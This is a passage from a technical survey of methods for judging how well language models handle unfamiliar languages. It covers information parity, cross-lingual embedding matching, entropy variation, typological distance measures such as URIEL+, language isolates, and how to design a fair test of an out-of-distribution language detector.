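Scores based on probabilities also differed from scores based on direct questions. When Chen and Jumelet asked the post-trained Llama which of two sentences was correct, it chose correctly 57% of the time, but it gave the correct sentence a higher probability 79% of the time. Gemma 4 scored 82% when asked directly and 76% by probability. Putting a short sentence in the tested language before each pair raised the probability-based scores, especially in languages with little text, so a low score without that sentence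 may understate a model's knowledge of the language.

The pairs test only agreement between a subject and its verb, which a model can get right without understanding the sentence. Accuracy on agreement may not generalise to other grammar either. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever" that are normally acceptable only in certain contexts, such as after a negation. Averaged over six models, accuracy in Icelandic was 66.7% on these items and 86.4% on agreement, and in Armenian 73.4% and 91.8%. One model, EuroLLM 9B, was correct on only 6.4% of the 47 Icelandic polarity pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, so even with so few pairs, this score shows a systematic preference for the wrong form.

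### Comparing sentences with their translations

Translations allow a test closer to meaning. *Information parity*, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024, divides the total negative log-probability of an English text by that of its translation. In the earlier example, with 75 nats for English and 450 for an unseen script, the parity would be 0.17. A value near 1 means that the model predicts the language about as efficiently as English. According to *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025), information parity predicts task performance better than the number of tokens per word does.

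The ratio can also rise because a model gets worse at English. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) studies models that may lose some of their English when they are adapted to a single language. It therefore uses the same English log-probabilities, taken from a separate English model, for every comparison. An operator comparing two releases of a model should do the same.

A second method compares internal vectors. *Language Ranker* (2024) averages the cosine similarity between sentences and their English translations over several layers. However, in some languages unrelated sentences are about as similar as translations, so a high average proves little. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, count correct matches instead. With n sentences and their translations, the score at one layer is

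(1/n) × the number of i for which c_ii > c_ij and c_ij's mirror image c_ji, for every j ≠ i,

where c_ij is the similarity between sentence i in the language and sentence j in English. Sentence i counts only if it and its own translation are closer to each other than to any other sentence on either side. The final score averages over the layers.

With 100 sentences, a random pair would pass about once in 199 attempts, so even a score of 0.05 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kargaran and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using nine models trained mostly on English. The correlation across languages averaged 0.90. Lopo and colleagues found much weaker correlations, but they used raw similarities and a different outcome, how well a skill transfers between two languages, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

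Sets of a hundred translated sentences are available in far more languages than exams are. Kargaran and colleagues assembled 103 Bible verses in 1,401 combinations of language and script. The verses may be too easy to match, since they are full of names and some models have probably trained on the same translations. The correlation of 0.90 also comes only from languages that have exams. Nobody can check it directly for languages without exams, which are the ones an operator would use the method for. A model whose middle layers represent a language similarly to English may also still write poor replies in that language.

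### How much uncertainty varies between questions

Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, use no translations. They expect a model to answer different questions with similar confidence in a familiar language, but to be confident about some and unsure about others in an unfamiliar one. They measure this variation from the model's replies, without checking whether the replies are correct.

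The method has the model write a short answer to each question and averages the entropy of its next-token probabilities over that answer. It then takes the standard deviation of these averages across all the questions in a language. For example, three questions might give averages of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one language and 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 in another. The mean is 1.0 in both, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so the second language should be less familiar to the model.

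The study, published in July 2026, tested 11 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in eight Turkic languages, English and Russian. Four of the Turkic languages were tested in two scripts each, which gave 14 combinations of language and script, or 154 when each was paired with every model. The researchers computed the signals from roughly 130 to 220 questions per language and measured accuracy on other questions, with a different prompt.

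Accuracy correlated more strongly with the variation in entropy (−0.54) than with mean entropy (−0.49). The variation was the better predictor in all five model families, but the difference was statistically clear only in Gemma 3, where the absolute correlations were 0.66 for the variation and 0.32 for the mean. The evidence for the main idea is therefore only suggestive.

Galyukshev and Alimova combined the variation in entropy with two other measures in a linear formula. One is a tokenizer ratio, the standard deviation of token length in characters divided by the average number of tokens per word. The other is the model's average accuracy in English and Russian. To test the formula, they fitted it to 13 of the 14 combinations of language and script and predicted accuracy on the one left out. The table shows how much of the variance in accuracy each set of measures explained (100% would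 be perfect prediction) and the average error in percentage points.

| Measures used | Variance explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 9% | 15.0 |
| Variation in entropy | 23% | 13.2 |
| Baseline: the model's average accuracy in the other 13 | 44% | 11.1 |
| Variation in entropy and two tokenizer statistics | 47% | 10.9 |
| English and Russian accuracy, tokenizer ratio | 73% | 8.1 |
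| English and Russian accuracy, tokenizer ratio, variation in entropy | 75% | 7.7 |

Without the English and Russian scores, the best combination explained 47% of the variance, hardly more than the baseline. Adding the variation in entropy to those scores and the tokenizer ratio raised the variance explained only from 73% to 75%. When the researchers left out a whole model instead of a language, adding the entropy measure lowered it from 67% to 55%.

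The English and Russian scores contribute most to distinguishing strong models from weak ones. But a model's scores in those two languages stay the same whichever language is being assessed, so they cannot help an operator decide which languages that model handles well. The formula's accuracy within a single model is more relevant to that decision. Given two languages, it picked the one the model understood better 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

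The 75% may also be somewhat too high. English and Russian are among the 14 cases the formula predicts, although their accuracy is one of its inputs. When Kazakh in Latin script is left out, the same questions in Cyrillic remain in the fitting data.

The tokenizer ratio works, but not for the reason Galyukshev and Alimova give. In their results, variation in token length has a correlation of +0.55 with accuracy. They argue the opposite, that token lengths vary more in a poorly covered language, because the tokenizer breaks some words into single characters and finds borrowed tokens for others. A likelier explanation is that a well-covered language has both long and short tokens, while an uncovered one has mostly short fragments.

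The ratio depends only on the tokenizer and the text, so two models with the same tokenizer get the same value regardless of their training. This may explain some of the largest errors. The formula underestimated the scores of Qwen3.5-35B, the strongest model, by 9.8 points on average and by 23.7 points for Uyghur in the Arabic script, where it scored about 78%. It overestimated the score of GigaChat3, a Russian model, by 29.6 points for Uzbek in Cyrillic. A detector built on these predictions would warn users about languages that Qwen3.5-35B handles well and miss some that GigaChat3 does not handle well.

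The entropy measure can fail when replies are cut short. Gemma 2 scored 9.9% in Tatar, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because more than 60% of its replies had no readable answer and Galyukshev and Alimova counted these as wrong. Its entropy varied unusually little in Tatar, which would normally suggest a familiar language. An operator should therefore check the share of unusable replies before interpreting the variation in entropy.

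Turkic languages resemble each other closely, and knowing Turkish or Russian helps a model understand them. The results may not carry over to Bantu or Dravidian languages, let alone to an isolate. The method also requires exam questions in the language, though not their answers, and most languages have no such questions. Galyukshev and Alimova suggest ordinary text, such as Wikipedia passages, as an alternative but have not tested it.

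Machine-translating existing questions would be the quickest substitute. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026) found that severely flawed questions were common in Icelandic tests made this way when nobody had checked the translations. A model's uncertainty could then vary because some questions make no sense, even if the model understands the language. The risk is greatest for the languages that translation systems handle worst, which are also the ones that most need a test.

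## Degrees of novelty across language families and isolates

Galyukshev and Alimova's results on Turkic languages may not hold for an isolate, and many other tests of detectors may have the same limitation. To judge whether a result for one unseen language will hold for another, an operator needs to measure how far each is from the training languages. Researchers use at least five kinds of measure, which often disagree. They are based on family trees, grammatical features, shared words and letters, script, and amount of text.

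### Distance on a family tree

Linguists arrange languages in family trees by common descent. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) use the trees in Glottolog, an online catalogue of languages, to measure how closely two languages are related. They trace the path from the root of a family to each language and compute the share of nodes that the two paths have in common. Close relatives score near 1, and languages from different families score 0.

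An isolate scores 0 with every other language, so the measure cannot show whether Basque is closer to Spanish than to Zulu. Scores are also hard to compare between families, because linguists have divided some families into more levels than others.

Languages can be similar for reasons other than shared descent. Norwegian and Icelandic both come from Old West Norse, while Danish comes from Old East Norse, so a tree of descent puts Norwegian closer to Icelandic than to Danish. But Danish and Norwegian readers can largely understand each other's texts, which Norwegian and Icelandic readers can't do. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, give this example to explain why they preferred a tree that a statistical model built from shared vocabulary.

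Catalogues also disagree about which languages are isolates. In *Automatically Identifying Language Family from Acoustic Examples in Low Resource Scenarios*, Wu, Zhong and Black (2020) looked up the same 195 languages in three catalogues and counted one isolate in Ethnologue, two in Wikipedia and three in Glottolog. The number of languages with no relative among the other 194 ranged from 10 to 18, depending on the catalogue. Anyone who reports results for isolates should therefore name the catalogue they used.

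### Grammatical features and URIEL+

Typological distance compares how languages work, whatever their history. Its most common source is URIEL+, a database that Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024), in *URIEL+*, built by extending an older one called URIEL. It describes each language by a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the language has a certain feature, such as articles that come before the noun. The default distance between two lists u and v is the angle between them, divided by π:

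d(u, v) = (1/π) arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ).

Suppose one language has the feature values (1, 1, 0, 1) and another has (1, 0, 1, 1). Each has three features and they share two, so the fraction in the brackets is 2/3 and the distance is about 0.27. Since no value is negative, the angle never exceeds a right angle and the distance never exceeds 0.5. Yet the original URIEL published distances from 0 to 1. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, tried to recompute them and concluded that URIEL's makers had probably doubled the formula. A distance of 0.4 can therefore mean that two languages are nearly as different as possible if the formula wasn't doubled, but moderately similar if it was.

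The angle also ignores features that both languages lack, because a pair of zeros adds nothing to u·v. Blaschke and colleagues instead use the proportion of known features on which two languages agree, so a shared absence counts as much as a shared presence.

Missing data is a more serious problem. Toossi and colleagues found that 31% of the 4,005 languages in the original URIEL had no information about grammar or sounds. The published distances suggest that URIEL treated these languages as having every feature, which would make any two of them identical. An isolate with no data could therefore have had a distance of zero from an undocumented language on another continent. Where only some values were missing, URIEL seems to have counted those features as absent.

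URIEL+ adds five databases and can compute typological distances for 4,366 languages, but 87% of its values are still missing. By default it gives no distance for two languages with no known features in common. To get one, users can fill in the missing values with a statistical method. SoftImpute, the best of the three methods, reached an F1 of 0.80 when Khan and colleagues hid a fifth of the known values and used it to predict them. That test covered only documented features, so the method may do worse on poorly documented languages.

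The original URIEL gave Croatian and Serbian a distance of 0.90, which is far too high for two varieties whose speakers understand each other easily. URIEL+ reduces the distance to 0.00. But it has no information about scripts, so the distance is still zero when the Serbian text is in Cyrillic and a model was trained only on Croatian in Latin script. It is also uncertain how well URIEL+ matches linguists' judgements. Across 20 pairs of languages from Central and South America, its rank correlation with a specialist measure was only 0.19.

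### Words, letters and amount of text

Researchers can compare vocabulary using lists of basic words, such as those for "hand" or "water". In Blaschke and colleagues' data, this measure correlated with tree distance at 0.87, so it adds little for languages with known relatives. It can still detect loanwords in an isolate.

Other measures need only some text in each language. One divides the number of characters that occur in both texts by the number that occur in either. Another does the same with trigrams (runs of three characters). These measures suit languages that nobody has described, but they depend on spelling and do not capture meaning. They also fall to nearly zero when two closely related languages use different scripts.

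Script is easy to check but by itself doesn't distinguish languages such as Kalamang, Basque and English, which all use Latin letters. The amount of training text can't rank unseen languages because it is zero for all of them. Researchers use proxies such as Wikipedia size or Joshi and colleagues' resource classes, which at best indicate how much stray text in a language a model's training data is likely to have included.

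### Isolates with plenty of text and isolates with little

Basque is an isolate, but it resembles other languages in some respects. It uses Latin letters and has borrowed from Latin for two thousand years, so *liburu* ("book") and *errege* ("king") resemble words in Spanish and Italian. It usually puts the verb last and case markers after the noun, as Turkish and Japanese do.

Basque also has a lot of text. In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) collected 4.3 million Basque documents containing 4.2 billion tokens and continued training Llama 2 on them. The resulting models rivalled GPT-4 Turbo in Basque proficiency but did worse at reading comprehension and factual questions. Official Basque language exams supplied 5,169 test questions. Few isolates have comparable resources, and *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) could even compare Basque, Spanish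 and English versions of the same benchmarks.

Burushaski, spoken in northern Pakistan, and Ainu, from northern Japan, are isolates too. Linguists have described the grammar of both in detail, so typological distances for them are based on real data. But both have far less text than Basque, and neither has a settled script. People write Burushaski in Arabic-based or Latin letters, and Ainu in Latin letters or katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. The choice of script could change a detector's result. Ainu in katakana would consist of characters that a model has seen in Japanese text, and a language identifier without an Ainu label might well label it Japanese.

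Aranese, by contrast, is a variety of Occitan from a valley in the Catalan Pyrenees. It has few speakers but several well-covered relatives.

| Language | Well-covered close relatives | Script | Text of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | None | Latin | Billions of tokens |
| Burushaski | None | Arabic-based or Latin | Very little |
| Ainu | None | Katakana or Latin | Very little |
| Aranese | Catalan, Spanish, French | Latin | Little |

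A model with Basque in its training data should treat Basque as ordinary input, while Burushaski may be new to it in every respect except a few loanwords and perhaps its letters. This difference matters most to an operator, and calling all three isolates "far" would hide it.

A language that has relatives can still be much like an isolate for a model if those relatives are missing from the training data. Guarani, one of Paraguay's official languages, is one of dozens of Tupian languages, but none of the others has much text. Kalamang has relatives in western New Guinea, but they are as rare on the web as it is.

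### Eight languages under several measures

In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (June 2026) compared how models handle English, German, Japanese, Chinese, Indonesian, Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw (also called Kachin). They treated the last three as low-resource. The main models were Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which are multilingual, and Olmo 3 7B, whose training data is mostly English. All were base versions, not trained to follow instructions. They tested the models on 997 sentences from FLORES+, translated into every language.

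The table gives each model's average perplexity per token, and BLEU for translation into English.

| Language | Gemma, perplexity | Gemma, BLEU | Qwen, perplexity | Qwen, BLEU | Olmo, perplexity | Olmo, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.2 | – | 31.6 | – | 31.1 | – |
| German | 29.1 | 35.36 | 13.4 | 36.90 | 19.8 | 35.42 |
| Japanese | 49.7 | 21.31 | 17.8 | 22.25 | 10.5 | 19.44 |
| Chinese | 131.9 | 22.82 | 51.0 | 24.99 | 12.2 | 21.87 |
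| Indonesian | 57.8 | 33.80 | 14.6 | 36.07 | 33.9 | 31.70 |
| Aranese | 442.5 | 16.39 | 289.6 | 19.48 | 588.8 | 13.12 |
| Guarani | 360.1 | 3.88 | 434.4 | 5.41 | 765.7 | 2.40 |
| Jinghpaw | 860.3 | 1.22 | 297.3 | 3.60 | 444.3 | 1.99 |

Perplexity separates the three low-resource languages from the other five in every model, but it predicts comprehension poorly among those three. Gemma assigns higher perplexity to Aranese than to Guarani, yet translates Aranese far better. Olmo assigns Jinghpaw the lowest perplexity of the three and translates it worst.

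The order of Aranese and Guarani in Gemma could easily be due to chance. A few Aranese sentences had very high perplexities, which raised the standard deviation to 2,978. With 997 sentences, the mean has a standard error of about 94, which is larger than the gap of 82 between the two languages. The order is reversed in Qwen and Olmo.

Olmo's perplexity on Japanese is also a third of its perplexity on English, though it was trained mostly on English. This is because perplexity averages surprisal over tokens, and Olmo's tokenizer splits the average Japanese sentence into 59 tokens and its English equivalent into 26. Since the sentences are translations of one another, their total surprisal is a fairer comparison. Multiplying the average number of tokens by the logarithm of the average perplexity gives a rough estimate of this total.

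| Language | Gemma, tokens | Gemma, nats | Qwen, tokens | Qwen, nats | Olmo, tokens | Olmo, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 100 | 26 | 91 | 26 | 89 |
| German | 35 | 118 | 41 | 106 | 41 | 122 |
| Japanese | 32 | 126 | 37 | 107 | 59 | 138 |
| Chinese | 29 | 143 | 27 | 106 | 49 | 122 |
| Indonesian | 31 | 124 | 41 | 109 | 40 | 141 |
| Aranese | 46 | 280 | 49 | 277 | 49 | 311 |
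| Guarani | 51 | 301 | 55 | 334 | 56 | 374 |
| Jinghpaw | 55 | 368 | 60 | 342 | 60 | 365 |

English now has the lowest surprisal in all three models, and Aranese has the lowest among the low-resource languages. These estimates are still somewhat too high where a few extreme sentences inflate the average perplexity, especially for Aranese in Gemma. Adding up the log-probabilities sentence by sentence would avoid this.

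Even after this correction, surprisal is not a reliable guide to comprehension. Qwen's surprisal, in nats, is about a fifth higher for Guarani than for Aranese, but its BLEU score for Guarani is less than a third as high. This is probably because Qwen recognises many Aranese words from Catalan, Spanish and French but can't predict their Aranese spellings. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that a model might understand Mirandese much better than it writes it, and the Aranese scores are evidence of something similar. A detector based on likelihood would probably flag both Aranese and Guarani, even though Qwen fails almost completely only on Guarani.

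The models know the three tested languages poorly, but that doesn't prove the languages were absent from training. Text in all three exists online, and the developers of Gemma and Qwen have not released the models' training data.

### Cosine similarity and tree edit distance

Sakajo and colleagues also averaged the models' internal token vectors for each sentence and measured the cosine similarity to its English translation. In the middle layers of Gemma and Qwen, the similarity was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, which Gemma could hardly translate. Olmo's similarities were lower for the low-resource languages. As with Language Ranker, a high average similarity proves little unless unrelated sentences score much lower, and Sakajo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

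Averaging discards how the tokens of a sentence relate to one another, so the researchers added a measure that keeps this information. It works as follows:

1. At a given layer, compute the distance between every pair of token vectors in a sentence and convert it into a similarity, 1 / (1 + distance).
2. Link the tokens into a tree that connects them all with the highest possible total similarity.
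3. Count the fewest insertions and deletions of tokens that would turn the English sentence's tree into that of its translation. What the tokens are doesn't matter, only how they are linked.
4. Divide by the number of tokens in the longer sentence.

In Gemma and Qwen, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian formed one group by this tree edit distance from English, and the three low-resource languages were further away. Aranese was the nearest of the three and Jinghpaw the farthest. In Olmo, all the languages were about equally far from English. The researchers conclude that multilingual models organise familiar languages alike and unfamiliar ones differently, and that similarity to English helps an unfamiliar language. German and Aranese are also the closest to English in URIEL+.

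Differences in sentence length could produce much of this pattern without any difference in organisation. Turning a tree with 27 tokens into one with 55 takes at least 28 insertions, so the distance between an average English sentence in Gemma and its Jinghpaw translation is at least 0.51. The same calculation gives minimums of 0.41 for Aranese and 0.47 for Guarani, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the other four languages. In Olmo, the minimum is 0.56 for Japanese and 0.54 for Guarani, so the two groups disappear, as they do in the published results. Dividing by the longer length in step 4 does not remove this effect. Comparing only sentences with equal token counts would show whether any of the pattern remains.

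The study also tested a version of Qwen with extra training in Japanese. Compared with the original, its perplexity was lower on Japanese (14.1 versus 17.8) but higher on Chinese (91.0 versus 51.0) and Guarani (503.9 versus 434.4). Its trees for Japanese sentences changed more than those for English or Chinese, while the distances between languages stayed about the same. Larger versions of the models gave similar results, except that the small Olmo's distinct pattern for English was absent from the middle and later layers of the large one.

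### Does relatedness, script or data best predict difficulty?

These three factors are hard to separate because languages close to English also tend to have a lot of text and use Latin letters. For models trained mainly on English, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, reports a correlation of 0.89 between a language's share of the training data and its typological distance. If a study measures only one of these two factors, the effect it finds will include much of the other's.

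For languages in the training data, the amount of text is usually the best predictor of a model's performance. In *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024) tested six kinds of model, three of them in several sizes, on sorting sentences in 204 languages by topic. They then fitted decision trees to predict the scores from each language's family, script, resource class and share of the training data. For languages a model had seen, the first factor the tree used was the share of training data in 22 of 31 settings.

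For unseen languages, the first split was by script in 23 settings and by language family in the other 8. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one simple task and from models that are now old and mostly small. Script and family also overlap. In several settings, the first split separated languages written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, from all others. Most languages that use Devanagari are related to Hindi, so either the shared script or the shared family could have helped the model.

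More recent work also finds that script matters, although it deals mainly with languages that models have seen. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps with another and found that pairs with the same script helped each other most, followed by pairs from the same family. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) asked models factual questions in a language other than the questions' original one. On two benchmarks, a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 and 13 percentage points. A shared language family made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for script and the model's general performance in the language of the question.

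*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) is weaker evidence that script matters. It grouped eight languages by how models performed on spatial reasoning and found three clusters: English, German and Spanish; Chinese, Japanese and Korean; and Arabic and Thai. The study links the clusters to how well the training data covers each script. But Korean has its own alphabet, and Arabic and Thai use unrelated scripts, so region or data volume would explain the grouping about as well.

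*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension more directly. The study used 40 short scenarios from an existing English benchmark, each followed by a yes-or-no question. For example, given "Lucy was deceived by Mary", did Mary deceive Lucy? Linguists translated the scenarios and questions into 11 other languages, and GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question 120 times. Native speakers answered between 94% and 98% of the questions correctly in every language.

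| Language | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Catalan | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Italian | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Chinese | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| German | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| English | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Russian | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| Turkish | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Arabic | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Dutch | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Greek | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 59% | 59% | 51% |

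English wasn't the best language for any model, although it usually dominates training data. Lexical closeness to Spanish predicted accuracy in all three models, while closeness to English had a weak effect that was negative in GPT-4o. A larger number of speakers helped much more in languages with non-Latin scripts. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit Romance languages better, and that other scripts need more data to reach the same level.

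These effects are less certain than the statistics suggest. Each language contributed about 5,000 answers per model, but there were only 12 languages, and the analysis assumed that answers varied only with question, distance, script and number of speakers. The researchers also chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that it did best. Number of speakers doesn't measure the amount of training text, either. Japanese has plenty of text, so its scores, which were close to the 50% expected from guessing, may reflect something about the Japanese versions of these 40 questions. None of the 12 languages is an isolate or likely to be absent from the models' training data.

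*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with English questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages. Across a sample of 100 well-documented languages, accuracy correlated with resource class at 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for Llama 3.3 and 0.60 for Gemma 3. Wikipedia size and the amount of annotated text predicted accuracy better than language family or region.

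That comparison puts language family at a disadvantage, because the sample's designers picked languages from as many families as possible and Arčon and colleagues counted each isolate as a family of one, so a classifier had few relatives to learn from. Their questions also measure what a model has read about a language, and all three models did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Still, the lowest scores don't suggest that isolates are a special case. Kutenai, an isolate of western North America, was among the ten lowest-scoring languages for Llama and Gemma, but so was Mixtec, which belongs to a large family.

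The best predictor also depends on the task. Blaschke and colleagues trained systems on one language and tested them on others, using 263 languages. Syntactic similarity was the best predictor for parsing, with an average correlation of 0.57. Trigram overlap was the best for topic classifiers that read only short runs of characters, at 0.65. When the topic classifiers used vectors from mBERT, no similarity measure had a correlation above 0.27, and whether mBERT had been trained on the languages mattered more. Accuracy averaged 68% if mBERT's pretraining data included both the training and test languages, 47% if it included only the test language, 36% if only the training language, and 33% if neither.

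On this evidence, the first thing to establish about a language is whether it was in the training data. Among languages that weren't, a familiar script seems to matter more than family alone, though mBERT's results for Faroese suggest that a close relative in the same script helps even more. A distant relative may not help. Qwen handles Chinese very well, but it translated Jinghpaw, which belongs to the same family, worse than it translated Guarani.

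An operator would therefore do better to record several measures for each language than to combine them. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) instead averages improved versions of the tree, typological and geographic distances into one number, which helps developers choose which language to train on for a given task. But someone interpreting an alert could not tell from that number whether the language has an unfamiliar script, which the tokenizer handles badly, or no known relatives, which may leave the model without any words it recognises.

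### What a detector might do with an isolate

No published test of an OOD detector appears to report results for isolates as a group, but several studies suggest what those results might be.

Rakshit and colleagues built family trees from the internal vectors of 12 older models, using 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages. They estimated how each language's token vectors were distributed, measured how much the distributions differed, and joined the most similar languages first. The trees largely matched the reference tree. Hindi and Urdu were grouped together despite their different scripts, but the Slavic languages split into Cyrillic and Latin groups. Languages with no close relative in the sample were hard to place with most of the models. In the trees from XLM-R, mBERT and a small Pythia model, Greek was next to Welsh, which shares little vocabulary with it.

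The method has to join every language to something, so the pairing of Greek and Welsh may only mean that both were far from everything else. A detector based on distance to the nearest cluster would keep that information, and might flag an isolate more easily than a language with a familiar relative nearby. Isolates might also be easier for language identifiers to recognise. In *SIGTYP 2021 Shared Task* (2021), a competition on recognising languages from speech, the best system reached an F1 of 0.79 for Basque and averaged 0.40 for the Indo-European languages. However, the systems were trained to recognise Basque, and it is only one isolate.

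*From Isolates to Families* (2025) comes closer to a detection test. It trained neural networks to assign languages to families from word lists, grammatical features or both, with a category for languages without a family, and tested them on four isolates: Basque, Bangime (Mali), Kusunda (Nepal) and Mapudungun (Chile and Argentina). The network that used both kinds of data tended to label all four as unclassified. The network that used only grammatical features labeled Basque as unclassified 47% of the time and as Sino-Tibetan 39%. A detector that relied on typology could also mistake an isolate for a member of a known family, but the study used no running text, so it doesn't show how a text detector would behave.

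Chat models make a similar error when asked to name a related language. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) gave models puzzles in unfamiliar languages, and the models often mistook isolates for invented languages. When asked for languages related to Bangime, an isolate, a model named languages from the same region, such as Dogon, or made one up. The models did note that a language was an isolate when the prompt first asked about language families.

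A proper test would have to separate the effect of having no relatives from the effects of script and data. It would need a model with searchable training data, such as Apertus, and languages of four kinds:

| | Well-covered relative in training | No relative in training |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Galician | Basque |
| Not in the training data | A Romance language that a search of the data doesn't find | Burushaski or Ainu, if a search doesn't find them |

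Within each row, the languages should match as closely as possible in script, number of tokens per character and, in the top row, amount of training text. Galician and Basque are a reasonable pair because both use Latin letters and have Spanish as a neighbour. All the test texts should be translations of the same passages, so that a detector can't succeed by picking up a change of topic. A comprehension test on the same languages would show whether the ones a detector misses are also the ones on which a model scores well.

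The bottom right cell would be the hardest to fill. Few isolates have a translation of a common text but are absent from a large web corpus. The test could add languages like Kalamang, whose relatives are equally rare, and report them separately to see whether isolates differ from them. Each language should count once in the analysis, because a thousand sentences of Burushaski are still evidence about only one isolate.

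## Building a test and setting a threshold

A fair test of a detector needs text in languages that the model was certainly not trained on, including at least one language isolate. An operator can ensure this by training a small model with some languages left out. Basque is a good choice for the isolate because there is plenty of text to test a model trained without it. It is unsuitable for testing most large models because their training data contains so much of it.

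### Withholding languages

Suppose the operator trains a small model on English, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Russian, Turkish, Arabic and Hindi, and holds out Basque as an unseen language. Removing text labeled Basque may leave stray Basque under other labels, so the operator should also search the remaining text for distinctive Basque words and build the tokenizer without Basque. To test how much a related language in the training data matters, the operator has to withhold a whole family. Here, withholding Turkish is enough, because the corpus has no other Turkic language.

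A second copy of the model, trained on the same data plus Basque, makes a useful control. Both copies process the same Basque sentences with the same tokenizer, so a large difference in their OOD scores must come from training. If the scores are about the same, they reflect something else, such as spelling.

Withholding a language from the detector but not from the model takes less work. For example, the Portuguese cluster can be deleted from a set of Mahalanobis distances. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies the language model that wrote a text, trains its rejection step similarly. It removes the true author from the candidates but keeps the closest rival, so the step learns to reject a wrong candidate even when it matches well. For languages, this would mean removing Portuguese and keeping Spanish. But the model would still have learned Portuguese, and its probabilities and vectors for Portuguese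 text would reflect that. This method can supply practice examples, but the final test still needs languages that the model has not seen.

Results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. The energy score changed direction between OpenLLaMA and Falcon-RW. The operator should therefore use the small model to choose a method, then repeat the test on the model that people will use. If that model's training data are secret, an open model with searchable data, such as Apertus, is the next best choice.

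### Eight groups of test text

The test set should range from ordinary text to text that is new to the model in every respect. For the small model above, it could look like this:

| Group | Example | Should the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known language | Spanish sentences kept out of training | No |
| Known language, new topic | Spanish legal text | No |
| Dialect | Moroccan Arabic | Only if the training data lack it |
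| Near relative | Galician | Yes, though the model may understand it |
| Unrelated language, familiar script | Swahili | Yes |
| Isolate | Basque | Yes |
| Unfamiliar script | Georgian | Yes |
| Shuffled text | Spanish with its words in random order | No, but the score is informative |

Georgian has both an unfamiliar script and no relative among the training languages. Adding Punjabi, which is related to Hindi but written here in the Gurmukhi script, would help separate the two effects. The shuffled Spanish is a control that contains the same words as ordinary Spanish, so an identifier that ignores word order will give both nearly the same score, while perplexity will be higher for the shuffled text. If shuffled Spanish gets a higher score than Galician, the detector is more sensitive to odd word order than to a new language.

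As in the proposed test for isolates, most of these texts should be translations of the same sentences. FLORES+ covers 225 language varieties and the UDHR collection covers 418 languages, according to Fedorova and colleagues. Using both gives the operator texts on two topics in each language. If the Spanish version of the declaration scores higher than Basque sentences from FLORES+, topic affects the detector's score more than language does. Both collections are public, so a commercial model may have been trained on them, but an operator who trains a small model can leave them out of the training data.

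Neither collection resembles chat messages. *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* (van der Goot, 2025) covers many more domains. Its test data includes social media posts in 59 languages, news in 77, and a collection in 54 languages that ranges from medical text to learners' essays. These texts are not translations of one another, so they are better for measuring false alarms in known languages than for comparing languages.

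Translation preserves content but not length, so the operator should also cut the texts to several lengths and compare languages at each length. Because Chinese has more content per character, it is better to cut Chinese texts and their translations at matching phrases.

An evaluation should report results separately for each group and language. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the texts in nine distant languages and 10% of those in Galician. The average is 90%, which looks good even though the detector misses nearly all the Galician. Fedorova and colleagues ran separate tests on closely related languages for this reason.

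### Traps in the test data

The shortage of non-religious text in small languages affects test sets too. In *FineWeb2*, 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. If a test uses Bible verses for the unseen languages and web pages for the known ones, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising scripture. Adding Bible verses in the known languages fixes this. If the detector flags verses in a known language such as Spanish as often as verses in an unseen one, it has learned to recognise the topic instead of the language.

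Labels can be wrong on a large scale. After language identification, the *FineWeb2* team had two terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and little presence on the web, but most of the text was English and German. A filter based on common Dagbani words removed very little, because the team had taken its word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contained untranslated English articles. With a cleaned list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text.

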